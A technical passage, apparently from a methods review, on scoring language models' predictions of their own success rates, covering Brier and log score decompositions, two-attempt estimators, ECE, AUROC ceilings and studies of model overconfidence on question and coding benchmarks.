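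Making few attempts per task is reasonable if the aim is to measure average performance. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average over M tasks is the variance of the true rates plus the average of p(1 − p)/k, all divided by M. For tasks drawn at random in the proportions of the invented example, one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points for ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. But one attempt per task is too few to estimate any single task's success rate with useful precision.

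Treating repeated attempts at the same few tasks as separate observations also makes an average look more certain than it is. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used 15 tasks with five attempts each and reports that intervals calculated this way are typically about 1.5 times narrower than intervals that resample whole tasks. It uses the wider intervals, which is right if the average is meant to apply to other tasks.

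To get more out of a few attempts per task, a researcher can let the tasks inform each other. The beta-binomial model assumes that each task's success rate is drawn from one beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). The researcher finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable, and then estimates each task's rate as

(a + successes) / (a + b + attempts).

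*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fitted such a curve for each model over 57 problems.

Suppose the model makes three attempts at each of the 100 tasks in the invented example. On average it solves about 37 tasks three times, 13 twice, 13 once and 37 never. The beta distribution that best fits these counts has a = b = 0.27, so its curve is high near success rates of 0 and 1 and low in between.

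| Successes out of 3 | Measured rate | Pooled estimate | Average true rate of such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Pooling moves every measured rate 15% of the way towards the overall mean of 0.5. This clearly improves the estimates at the extremes, because the tasks with three successes include two or three lucky boundary tasks. It makes the estimates in the middle slightly worse, because the true rates have three separate values and no beta curve has that shape. Overall, the average squared error falls from 0.029 to 0.025.

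All of this gain comes from the boundary tasks, whose true rate happens to equal the mean. On the 40 easy tasks, the pooled estimates average 0.88 when the true rate is 0.95, and on the hard tasks they are too high by the same amount. Judged against the easy-task estimates, the informed forecaster's 0.95 would look overconfident by 0.07, even though it is exactly right. With ten attempts per task and the same curve, the pull toward the mean would shrink from 15% to about 5%.

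Pooling also assumes that the tasks come from a common population. Milletarì and Kundu caution that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different statistical model, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If a benchmark combines routine bookkeeping with hard programming, pooling everything lowers the estimated success rates for bookkeeping and raises those for programming, so it is better to fit a separate curve to each kind. The researcher should not use the language model's self-predictions to decide which tasks to pool or what their success rates are likely to be, because the estimates would then lean towards the predictions they are supposed to check.

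## Scoring a self-prediction against the success rate

A researcher who knows a task's success rate can split the expected Brier score of any self-prediction into a part due to a wrong estimate and a part due to chance.

### The two parts of the Brier score

Let Y be the outcome of one attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A self-prediction q scores (1 − q)² if the attempt succeeds, which happens with probability p, and q² if it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

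p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p.

Adding p² and taking it away again gives

expected score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term, (q − p)², is the excess loss. It is zero when the forecaster states the exact success rate, and it grows with the square of the error. The second term, p(1 − p), is the irreducible loss. It doesn't contain q, so the forecast can't change it. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

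In the invented example, the three forecasters have these expected scores:

| Forecaster | Easy and hard tasks | Boundary tasks | All 100 tasks | Excess loss, all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.088 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.162 |
| Overclaiming | 0.0475 | 0.4525 | 0.1285 | 0.0405 |

On boundary tasks, the informed forecaster's Brier score of 0.25 is entirely irreducible. The overclaiming forecaster's score of 0.4525 is the same 0.25 plus 0.2025, the square of the 0.45 gap between its forecast and the success rate. The Brier score therefore distinguishes the two forecasters, while yes-or-no accuracy does not.

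The raw score can be misleading. The constant forecaster's excess loss is 0.2025 on each easy or hard task and zero on the boundary tasks, where 0.5 happens to be the right answer. But its raw score is 0.25 at every level of difficulty, which makes its self-knowledge look equally poor everywhere.

### The log score

The other common way to grade probabilities is the log score, which is −ln q after a success and −ln(1 − q) after a failure. Lower is again better. Its expected value is the sum of two terms:

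divergence = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The divergence is zero only when q equals p, so it corresponds to the excess loss. The entropy depends only on p and corresponds to the irreducible loss. On a boundary task, the informed forecaster's expected log score is 0.693, all of it entropy. The overclaiming forecaster's is 1.524, of which 0.830 is divergence. On an easy task, both have an expected log score of 0.199.

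Every proper score splits in a similar way. A score is proper if a forecaster minimises its expected value by stating the true probability. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) gives the general definitions. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes that the irreducible parts of the Brier and log scores have very similar curves when scaled to the same peak. Boundary tasks therefore still look worse under the log score.

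The excess parts differ more. A forecaster who states a probability of 1 and then sees a failure gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite log score, which makes the average log score infinite too. The Brier score is therefore easier to use with language models, which may well output a probability of exactly 1.

### What relabelling the predictions can fix

Replacing each number a forecaster states with the average success rate of the tasks that received it removes some of the excess loss. The overclaiming forecaster states 0.95 for 60 tasks, 40 easy and 20 boundary, and attempts at these succeed 80% of the time. Changing every 0.95 to 0.8 lowers its excess loss over all 100 tasks from 0.0405 to 0.027.

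The other 0.027 remains because the forecaster gives the same number to two kinds of task. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate this "grouping" loss from miscalibration for any proper score and show that relabelling can reduce only the miscalibration. To reduce the grouping loss, the predictions must carry more information about the tasks. The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated because its 0.5 matches the average success rate, so its entire excess of 0.162 is grouping loss.

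### Capability calibration

Yang and colleagues built an evaluation framework around the excess loss. In their terms, "response calibration" compares a stated probability with the correctness of one sampled answer, and "capability calibration" compares it with the success rate on the question. Their capability score is the average of (q − p)² over the questions. Their main theorem is that this score equals the expected response-level Brier score minus the average variance of correctness. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), so the theorem is the split derived above, averaged over questions and rearranged.

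The mathematics is older than language models. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009), for example, gives (q − p)² as the divergence of the Brier score. Yang and colleagues made the success rate the explicit target for language models and tested ways of predicting it. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) has since used their definition in a preliminary analysis of two models that answer questions about audio.

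Despite its name, capability calibration demands more than calibration in the usual sense, which the constant forecaster already has.

### Whether the two targets call for different predictions

Yang and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of calibration have different optimal predictions. For capability calibration, the best prediction is the success rate. For response calibration, they say, it is 1 if the sampled answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

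This holds for a judge who sees the answer and can tell whether it is right. The proof fixes an answer the model has already produced and finds the number closest to its correctness. A forecaster who sees only the question must choose a number before the model answers. If the forecaster states q and the success rate is p, the expected response-level loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. With a success rate of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21 and stating 1 gives 0.30. For self-predictions made before the attempt, the same number is therefore best under both targets.

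The disagreement disappears once we specify what information the forecaster has. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that loss is irreducible only relative to what the forecaster can observe. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.5 on a question, and a judge can sort its answers into two equally common kinds, one correct 90% of the time and the other 10%. The irreducible loss is 0.25 for someone who sees only the question, 0.09 for this judge, and zero for a judge who can recognise every correct answer.

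### What one attempt per task can show

Two forecasters who predict the same attempts have the same irreducible loss, because their predictions don't affect it. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) makes this point about classifiers in general. The difference between the forecasters' expected scores therefore equals the difference between their excess losses, so one attempt per task is enough to rank them if there are enough tasks.

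Even 20 boundary tasks can be enough to tell the overclaiming forecaster from the informed one when the errors are large. With one attempt at each task, the overclaiming forecaster gets a better Brier score only if at least 15 of the 20 attempts succeed, which happens about 2% of the time.

Yang and colleagues checked how often using single answers leads to choosing the wrong method of obtaining a prediction. For each of 21 combinations of a model and a question set, they found the best method using 100 answers per question, then simulated the choice using one answer per question. The two choices could differ in six combinations. For gpt-oss-20b, they differed in 12.3% of simulations on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and in 6.0% on AIME, a harder set from a mathematics competition. On MATH-500, the two leading methods had similar errors (0.019 and 0.022), so choosing the wrong one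 added little error. On AIME, the errors were further apart (0.058 and 0.097), but there were only 90 questions.

One would expect noise to produce these disagreements. Yang and colleagues attribute them to the randomness of the single-answer target, and more questions would make them rarer.

More questions don't help with comparing different levels of difficulty, because the irreducible loss then no longer cancels.

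One prediction method that Yang and colleagues tested on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had nearly the same error against measured success rates on TriviaQA (0.110) and on GPQA (0.107), a set of graduate-level science questions. Their results for random guessing imply an average irreducible loss of roughly 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.12 on GPQA. If the method had been scored against one answer per question, its error would have been about 0.17 on TriviaQA and 0.23 on GPQA, and a reader might have concluded that its predictions were much worse on the science questions.

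### Correcting for a limited number of attempts

In practice the researcher has a measured rate instead of the true one. If r is the share of k attempts that succeeded, then

expected value of (q − r)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/k.

The extra term is the variance of the measured rate. With five attempts per task, a forecaster who states the exact success rate still scores 0.05 on average when p is 0.5 and 0.0095 when p is 0.95. Both scores are one fifth of what they would be with a single attempt. More attempts shrink them further, but the score at 0.5 stays more than five times as large as the score at 0.95.

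A correction removes the extra term. The researcher computes

(q − r)² − r(1 − r)/(k − 1)

for each task and averages the results. The divisor is k − 1 because r(1 − r) is on average slightly smaller than p(1 − p), by a factor of (k − 1)/k. Dividing by k − 1 cancels that factor and leaves p(1 − p)/k on average. With five attempts at each boundary task, the informed forecaster's average falls from 0.05 to 0, and the overclaiming forecaster's falls from 0.2525 to 0.2025.

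The corrected value for a single task can be negative. If a forecaster states 0.5 and three out of five attempts succeed, the squared difference is 0.01 and the correction is 0.06, which leaves −0.05. Replacing negative values with zero would bias the average upward, so the researcher should keep them.

Yang and colleagues give this correction and note that it cannot change the ranking of methods on the same questions, because it subtracts the same amount from every method's score. They report uncorrected scores, which is reasonable with 100 answers per question, since the extra term is at most 0.0025. A comparison between easy and boundary tasks needs the correction if there are only five or ten attempts per task.

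*Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) derives the same kind of unbiased estimate for medical predictions, using several labels per case instead of repeated attempts. The estimate requires at least two labels per case, just as the formula above requires at least two attempts.

### The simplest case: two attempts

With two attempts, the corrected value simplifies to

(q − Y₁)(q − Y₂),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two outcomes. Each factor averages q − p, and because the attempts are independent, the product averages (q − p)². A researcher can therefore estimate the average excess loss without estimating any task's success rate precisely.

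For the overclaiming forecaster on a boundary task, the product is 0.0025 if both attempts succeed, 0.9025 if both fail and −0.0475 if one succeeds and one fails. The average is 0.2025, as expected. For the informed forecaster, the product is 0.25 when the outcomes match and −0.25 when they differ. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is zero.

The second attempt shows whether outcomes on the same task tend to agree. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with coins. A forecaster may give heads a 50% probability because it knows that a coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. Tossing each coin only once does not distinguish these cases.

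Suppose a forecaster states 0.5 on many tasks. Either every task has a success rate of 0.5, or half have a rate of 0.95 and half 0.05. With one attempt per task, in both cases half the attempts succeed and the Brier score is 0.25. With two attempts per task, the outcomes match on 50% of tasks in the first case and 90.5% in the second. The average product of the two errors (outcome minus forecast) is 0 in the first case and 0.2025 in the second.

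Johnson and colleagues use the product to build confidence intervals for a predictor's error that hold whatever the true probabilities are. Such intervals are impossible with only one outcome per input. They also trained image classifiers on pairs of human labels to estimate their own error. On one set of ambiguous images, their best version estimated its average squared error as 0.054, close to the actual 0.052. An ordinary ensemble of eight networks estimated its error as 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053.

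The two-attempt estimate is noisy for small sets of tasks. On the 20 boundary tasks, it has a standard error of 0.06 for the informed forecaster and 0.09 for the overclaiming one, so a difference of 0.20 would be suggestive at best. With 200 such tasks, the standard errors fall to about 0.02 and 0.03, which is easily small enough to detect that difference.

### Randomness in the self-prediction

The self-prediction varies from one request to the next too, and this adds to the excess loss. If q̄ is the average of the probabilities a model would state for a task, the expected excess loss is

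(q̄ − p)² + variance of q.

The first part is the model's systematic error, and the second comes from inconsistency between its predictions. Suppose a model alternates between predicting 0.3 and 0.7 on a task with a success rate of 0.5. Its average prediction is exactly right, so its systematic error is zero and its excess loss of 0.04 is all variance. A model that always predicts 0.7 has the same excess loss, but all of it is systematic error.

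Averaging several statements helps the first model but not the second. With five independent statements, the variance part falls to a fifth. The mean of several statements is appropriate for a researcher who wants to know what the model's statements contain on average. If the user will ask only once, the score of a single statement is more relevant, because that user is exposed to all of the inconsistency.

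A researcher can separate systematic error from variance in the predictions by asking for two self-predictions, q₁ and q₂, and running two attempts, with outcomes Y₁ and Y₂. The average of (q₁ − Y₁)(q₂ − Y₂) estimates the squared systematic error, and the average of (q₁ − q₂)²/2 estimates the variance. This works only if the predictions and attempts all come from separate conversations, because stating a probability may influence an attempt that comes straight after it.

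Repeating the same request may also miss differences caused by wording. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) asked models moral questions in several forms and repeated some of the requests at a temperature of 1. In 40% of the repeated cases, every repetition gave the same answer. Differences between repetitions accounted for at least half the variation in only 30 of 414 combinations of model set-up and question. Self-predictions may behave differently from moral judgements, but this result is a reason to vary the wording as well as repeat the request. Otherwise, an error caused by one phrasing will look like a fixed feature of the model's self-knowledge.

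When the prediction is the share of sampled answers that match the model's most common answer, its variance falls as more answers are sampled. Yang and colleagues increased the number of sampled answers from 5 to 20, and this method's error for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on GPQA fell from 0.246 to 0.208. The lower variance could account for up to 0.0375 of that 0.038 drop.

Weather forecasters have the same difficulty when they compare sets of simulations of different sizes. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that the uncorrected log score, also called the Ignorance score, can favour biased forecasts with many simulations over unbiased ones with fewer. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) discusses "fair" scores, which correct for the number of simulations. For language models, the simplest precaution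 is to give each method the same number of samples.

### How well three open models predict their success rates

Yang and colleagues applied their framework to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, mathematics and exams. In each case the predictor saw the question but no answer. They compared three main methods:

- **Stated confidence.** The model reasons about its chances and writes a probability, guided by a scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".
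- **P(True).** The model answers yes or no to whether it can answer the question correctly, and the researchers take the probability it gives to "Yes" relative to "No".
- **Linear probe.** A simple classifier computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity after it has read the question. The researchers choose the weights using measured success rates on training questions.

They also recalibrated the first two methods with isotonic regression, which uses training questions to map each stated number to an observed success rate without reversing the order of the predictions. These were the average squared errors on TriviaQA:

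| Method | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess between 0 and 1 | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 |
| P(True) | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
| Linear probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

Random guessing is a weak baseline. A stronger one is to predict a model's average success rate on every question, which requires no knowledge of the individual questions. This would give an error of about 0.19 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and 0.16 for gpt-oss-20b. The stated confidence of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had a larger error than this baseline, while gpt-oss-20b's error was clearly smaller.

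Recalibration shows what kind of error each model made. It lowered the error of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's stated confidence by 0.088, but the remaining 0.184 was barely below the error of a constant prediction. Most of the remaining error was grouping loss, because the model gave similar numbers to questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. The linear probe did much better, so the model's internal activity held information about its chances of success that its stated confidence did not convey.

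On SimpleQA, recalibration lowered the error of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.47 to 0.03, mainly by replacing high numbers with numbers near zero. This was enough because the model answered only about 3% of these questions correctly on average. The recalibrated predictions had almost no correlation with the success rates of individual questions.

The best method depended on the model. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence had a lower error than the probe on five of the seven sets, including AIME (0.058 against 0.097). On the same AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had an error of 0.409, worse than random guessing, while its probe had an error of 0.058.

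The probes often failed on unfamiliar kinds of question. When Yang and colleagues trained a probe for gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems and tested it on SimpleQA, its error was 0.80. The model solves 96% of MATH-500 problems but only 4% of SimpleQA questions, and predicting 0.96 for every SimpleQA question would give an error of at least 0.84. Most of the probe's error could therefore come from predicting about the same success rate on SimpleQA as on mathematics problems. A probe's good score on familiar questions may partly reflect knowledge of the question set rather than a general ability to detect when the model will succeed.

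Probes trained on success rates estimated from 10 answers per question did about as well as those trained on rates from 100. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the error was lower with 10 answers (0.086 against 0.103). This fits the earlier argument that chance in the outcomes adds noise without changing the best prediction from the question alone.

All three models are small by current standards, and Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode switched off. They differ so much from one another that it is risky to extend the results to frontier models, or to long agent tasks, which these tests did not include. Outside researchers can't train probes on a model if its developer keeps its internal activity private, so for many frontier models they can test only what the model states or outputs.

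### Predicting and planning repeated attempts

A success rate also determines the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, usually called pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Yang and colleagues put each method's predictions into this formula and compared the results with measured values. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the probe's predictions had an average squared error of 0.158 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.299 for Qwen3-8B and 0.058 for gpt-oss-20b. The imaginary forecaster from earlier, who knows only whether one sampled answer is correct, had larger errors of 0.340, 0.417 and 0.222 for the same models.

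Qwen3-8B's probe did far worse at 64 attempts than at one, where its error was 0.058. This may be partly because the formula magnifies small errors on hard problems. Over 64 attempts, a success rate of 0.01 gives a 47% chance of at least one success, while a rate of 0.05 gives 96%. Confusing the two rates adds only 0.0016 to the excess loss for a single attempt. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee good pass@k predictions when many success rates are near zero.

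Self-predictions can also help allocate a limited number of attempts across tasks, provided correct answers can be recognised. If a task already has n attempts assigned, one more raises the chance of solving it by p(1 − p)ⁿ. Yang and colleagues give each new attempt to the task with the highest expected gain. A second attempt adds p(1 − p), which equals the irreducible loss, so second attempts are most valuable on boundary tasks.

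Suppose 200 attempts are to be divided among the 100 tasks in the invented example. With the informed forecaster's predictions, each boundary task gets four attempts, each easy or hard task gets one, and the remaining 40 attempts are spread over the easy and hard tasks as second attempts. This solves 60.65 tasks on average. The overclaiming forecaster's predictions imply that a second attempt is equally valuable on every task, so every task gets two attempts, and the average is 58.8. The constant forecaster's predictions lead to the same split.

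In tests by Yang and colleagues on MATH-500 and AIME, allocating attempts by measured success rate solved the most problems. Using stated confidence or the probes often did better than an equal split, and methods whose predictions were closer to the measured rates tended to allocate attempts better. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stated confidence worked about as well as the probe, so a user could have had most of the benefit without access to the model's internal activity.

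## Choosing between calibration and discrimination

Estimating the excess loss takes at least two attempts per task, and many studies of self-prediction make only one. They report calibration, usually as expected calibration error (ECE), or discrimination, usually as AUROC, or both. These measures can rank the same forecasters differently, and chance in the outcomes affects them in different ways.

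### ECE, AUROC and the Murphy decomposition

To compute the ECE, a researcher sorts the predictions into bins of similar value and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of attempts that succeeded. Over all bins b,

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |s_b − q_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in the bin, N is the total number, s_b is the share of successes in the bin and q_b is its average prediction. The overclaiming forecaster states 0.95 on 60 tasks, where 80% of attempts succeed on average, and 0.05 on 40 tasks, where 5% do. Its ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The informed forecaster's three numbers all match the results, so its ECE is 0. The constant forecaster also has an ECE of 0, because it says 0.5 every time and half of all attempts succeed.

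The AUROC compares every success with every failure. One attempt at each task in the invented example gives on average 50 successes and 50 failures, which make 2,500 pairs. The informed forecaster ranks 2,204 of them correctly, ties 252 and gets 44 wrong. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 2,330/2,500, or 0.932. The overclaiming forecaster cannot separate easy tasks from boundary tasks, so it has 652 ties and an AUROC of 0.86. The constant forecaster ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

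The Murphy decomposition, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, uses the same bins to split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = Σ (n_b/N)(q_b − s_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(s_b − m)² + m(1 − m),

where m is the base rate. The first term is the calibration error, which is the ECE with squares in place of absolute values. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the success shares of the bins spread around the base rate. More resolution means a lower score. Murphy's name for the last term is "uncertainty", and it depends only on the base rate. The equation is exact if all the predictions in a bin are equal and approximate if they differ.

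| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0 | 0.932 | 0 | 0.162 | 0.25 | 0.088 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overclaiming | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.0135 | 0.135 | 0.25 | 0.1285 |

The uncertainty term includes the variance of the success rates across tasks as well as the irreducible loss. In the example, the uncertainty term is 0.25, of which 0.162 is this variance and 0.088 is the average irreducible loss. A forecaster who knows the rates has a resolution equal to the full variance, while the overclaiming forecaster's resolution is 0.135. The difference of 0.027 is the grouping loss found earlier, and calibration error makes up the rest of the overclaiming forecaster's excess loss.

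### What each measure hides

A forecaster can have a perfect ECE without separating likely successes from likely failures. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), a paper on simple scoring rules for predicting risk, reports that trivial models that always predict the same class have the best possible calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5. Choosing a forecaster by its ECE can therefore reduce earnings. At the earlier stakes of one dollar gained or three lost, the constant forecaster declines every task and earns nothing, while the overclaiming forecaster, with its worse ECE, earns 12 dollars.

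Errors can also cancel or be diluted inside a bin. The overclaiming forecaster is wrong by 0.45 on every boundary task, but the gap in its top bin is only 0.15 because the bin also contains 40 correct predictions. Wide bins make this worse. Suppose a forecaster predicts 0.92 on tasks with a success rate of 0.99, and 0.98 on equally many tasks with a success rate of 0.91. With ten bins of equal width, all these predictions fall in the top bin, where the average prediction and the average success rate are both 0.95. The ECE is therefore 0, even though the forecaster gives higher predictions to the tasks with the lower success rate.

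The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. A forecaster that states 0.99 on easy tasks, 0.98 on boundary tasks and 0.97 on hard ones has the same AUROC as the informed forecaster, 0.932. But it predicts 98 successes in 100 attempts when the average number of successes is 50, and its ECE is 0.48.

A high AUROC does not necessarily come from self-knowledge. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on the exam questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One of their uncertainty measures was how hesitant an answer sounded to a second model. Some small models did surprisingly well on it. The second model tended to rate answers that ignored the instructions as highly uncertain, and many of those answers were wrong, so the measure was partly detecting bad formatting. The study also found that well-calibrated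 models were not necessarily good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Models built for step-by-step reasoning had much better ECE than other models but only slightly better AUROC.

Calibration errors are easier for a user to correct than discrimination errors. A user with a record of past attempts at similar tasks can remove most of the calibration error by relabelling the predictions, but this doesn't change their ranking, so that user should care more about discrimination. A user facing new kinds of task has no such record and depends on the model's own calibration.

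### The highest AUROC a forecaster can reach

Take two tasks at random and call their success rates h and l, with h the higher. The pair counts towards the AUROC only if one attempt succeeds and the other fails. A forecaster who states every rate exactly ranks the pair correctly if the likelier task succeeds and the other fails, which has probability h(1 − l). It ranks the pair wrongly in the opposite case, which has probability l(1 − h). The difference between these two probabilities is h − l, and its average over all pairs is D, the mean absolute difference between two random tasks' rates. Their sum averages 2m(1 − m), the chance of getting one success and one failure. The share of correct rankings is therefore

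highest AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4m(1 − m)).

In the invented example, D is 0.432 and m is 0.5, which gives 0.932 again. Doing better would require some way to tell in advance how a particular attempt will turn out.

Doctors have the same problem with models that predict who will fall ill. Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, shows that the AUROC of a perfectly calibrated risk model depends only on the distribution of risks in the population. For risks spread evenly over a range of width w, the AUROC is 1/2 + w/(12m(1 − m)), which is the formula above with D = w/3. For several other shapes, he finds that 1/2 + 0.28 × SD/(m(1 − m)) is a good approximation, where SD is the standard deviation of the risks, though it is too high when the risks are very widely spread.

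Correlations have a ceiling too. Suppose a researcher makes k attempts at each task and correlates the self-predictions with the measured rates. Even exact predictions correlate imperfectly, because the measured rates contain noise. If V is the variance of the true rates and W is the average of p(1 − p), then

highest correlation = √(V / (V + W/k)).

| Success rates spread evenly over | Highest AUROC | Highest correlation, 5 attempts per task | Highest correlation, 100 attempts per task |
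|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

A low AUROC within the boundary is therefore no evidence of poor self-knowledge. If all the boundary tasks have a success rate of exactly 0.5, as in the invented example, the informed forecaster scores 0.5 on them, the same as guessing. The maximum AUROC also differs between tasks with success rates of 0 to 0.2 and those with rates of 0.4 to 0.6, although the ranges are equally wide. A researcher who computed the AUROC in each of five equal bands of difficulty would find a lower score in the middle, even for a forecaster with perfect self-knowledge.

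More attempts per task raise the ceiling on the correlation, but not the ceiling on an AUROC computed from single outcomes. It therefore makes sense to compare a correlation with its ceiling, as *Strangers to Themselves* did with its figure of 0.24.

Measured success rates are more spread out than true ones, so computing the AUROC ceiling directly from them gives too high a value. If every task has a true rate of 0.5 and the researcher makes five attempts at each, two tasks' measured rates differ by about 0.25 on average. Putting that difference into the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.75, when the true ceiling is 0.5. It is better to fit a curve to the counts, as in the beta-binomial model, and compute D from the curve.

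*Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020), another paper on medical prediction, proposes a check that needs only one attempt per task. It compares the observed ROC curve (the curve whose area is the AUROC) with the one the predictions would produce if they were all correct. For a calibrated model, the two curves converge as the data grow. In the paper's example, the true risks p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and three forecasters state p, √p and p². All three have an observed AUROC of 0.83 because they rank the cases in the same order. If their predictions were correct, the AUROCs would be 0.83, 0.80 and 0.88, so the mismatch shows that the last two are miscalibrated. The constant forecaster also passes this test, because both of its AUROCs are 0.5. When a model's predictions are all close together, the check cannot show whether its success rates really are that similar or whether the model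 can't tell its tasks apart.

### Why random outcomes inflate the ECE

The ECE of 0 for the informed forecaster holds only for expected results. In a real run, luck moves the share of successes in a bin away from the prediction, and taking the absolute value turns every deviation into a positive gap, whichever way it went. If a bin holds n single attempts at tasks with success rate p, a perfectly calibrated forecaster shows an average gap of about

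√(2p(1 − p)/(πn)).

With 100 tasks in a bin, the expected absolute gap between a perfect forecaster's predicted probability and the observed success rate is about 0.04 at p = 0.5 and 0.017 at p = 0.95. If a researcher computed the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for boundary tasks, where p is near 0.5, and easy tasks, where p is near 0.95, the perfect forecaster would look more than twice as badly calibrated on the boundary tasks.

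The bias can put forecasters in the wrong order. With one attempt at each of the 100 tasks in the invented example, the average ECE is about 0.04 for the informed forecaster, 0.02 for the constant one and 0.10 for the overclaiming one. The constant forecaster scores better than the informed one because all its predictions share one large bin, where luck averages out more than in three small ones. For the same reason, a model that uses a fine scale of probabilities will tend to look worse than one that outputs only 0.5 or 0.9, if the researcher gives each value its own bin.

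Halving the number of attempts per bin makes the average gap about 40% larger, so a researcher with few tasks should use few bins. Making five attempts per task instead of one shrinks the gap at p = 0.5 from 0.04 to 0.018. The researcher can also estimate the bias by drawing artificial outcomes from the model's stated probabilities, computing their ECE, and averaging the results over many repetitions. This average is roughly the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would have, so only the amount above it is evidence of miscalibration.

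### Average overconfidence

Average overconfidence, the mean prediction minus the share of attempts that succeeded, is a simpler measure that avoids the problem. It contains no squares or absolute values, so good and bad luck cancel, and its expected value is exactly the average of q − p. Random outcomes make the estimate less precise but do not push it up. On the 20 boundary tasks with one attempt each, the informed forecaster averages 0 and the overclaiming forecaster 0.45, both with a standard error of 0.11.

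The standard error of a success rate measured over N tasks is at most 0.5/√N, or about 1.5 percentage points for a benchmark of 1,140 tasks. Sampling randomness alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would overestimate its success by ten percentage points on that many tasks.

Opposite errors also cancel, which is the measure's main weakness. The constant forecaster is too pessimistic by 0.45 on easy tasks and too optimistic by 0.45 on hard ones, so its average overconfidence is 0. A researcher can check for this cancellation by averaging each kind of task separately, as long as the grouping does not depend on the outcomes being scored.

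### Overconfidence on coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues measured average overconfidence and AUROC in three experiments, presented at ICLR 2026. The first experiment used 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The researchers warned each model in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake" and asked for its chance of solving the task in a single attempt. They turned off reasoning in models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before estimating its chance of success.

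Every model was overconfident, and most ranked the tasks better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, while the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, but Claude was the only family that seemed to be improving.

Sampling randomness cannot explain the overconfidence, for the reasons just given. It cannot explain the better-than-chance ranking either, since random outcomes pull the AUROC towards 0.5. It could explain part of why each model's AUROC was below 1. The researchers judged success from one solution per task, so nobody knows how much the success rates varied across tasks, or what AUROC a model would have achieved if it knew its own success rates exactly.

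The trend among the Claude models is also ambiguous, because each model has its own AUROC ceiling. Suppose an older model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while a newer model has a rate of 0.95 on half the tasks and 0.05 on the rest. The highest possible AUROC is 0.83 for the older model and 0.95 for the newer one, so the newer model could score higher just because its results are more consistent. Researchers could check this by having each model attempt every task a second time. The decline in the same models' overconfidence is stronger evidence of improvement, because it does not depend on such a ceiling.

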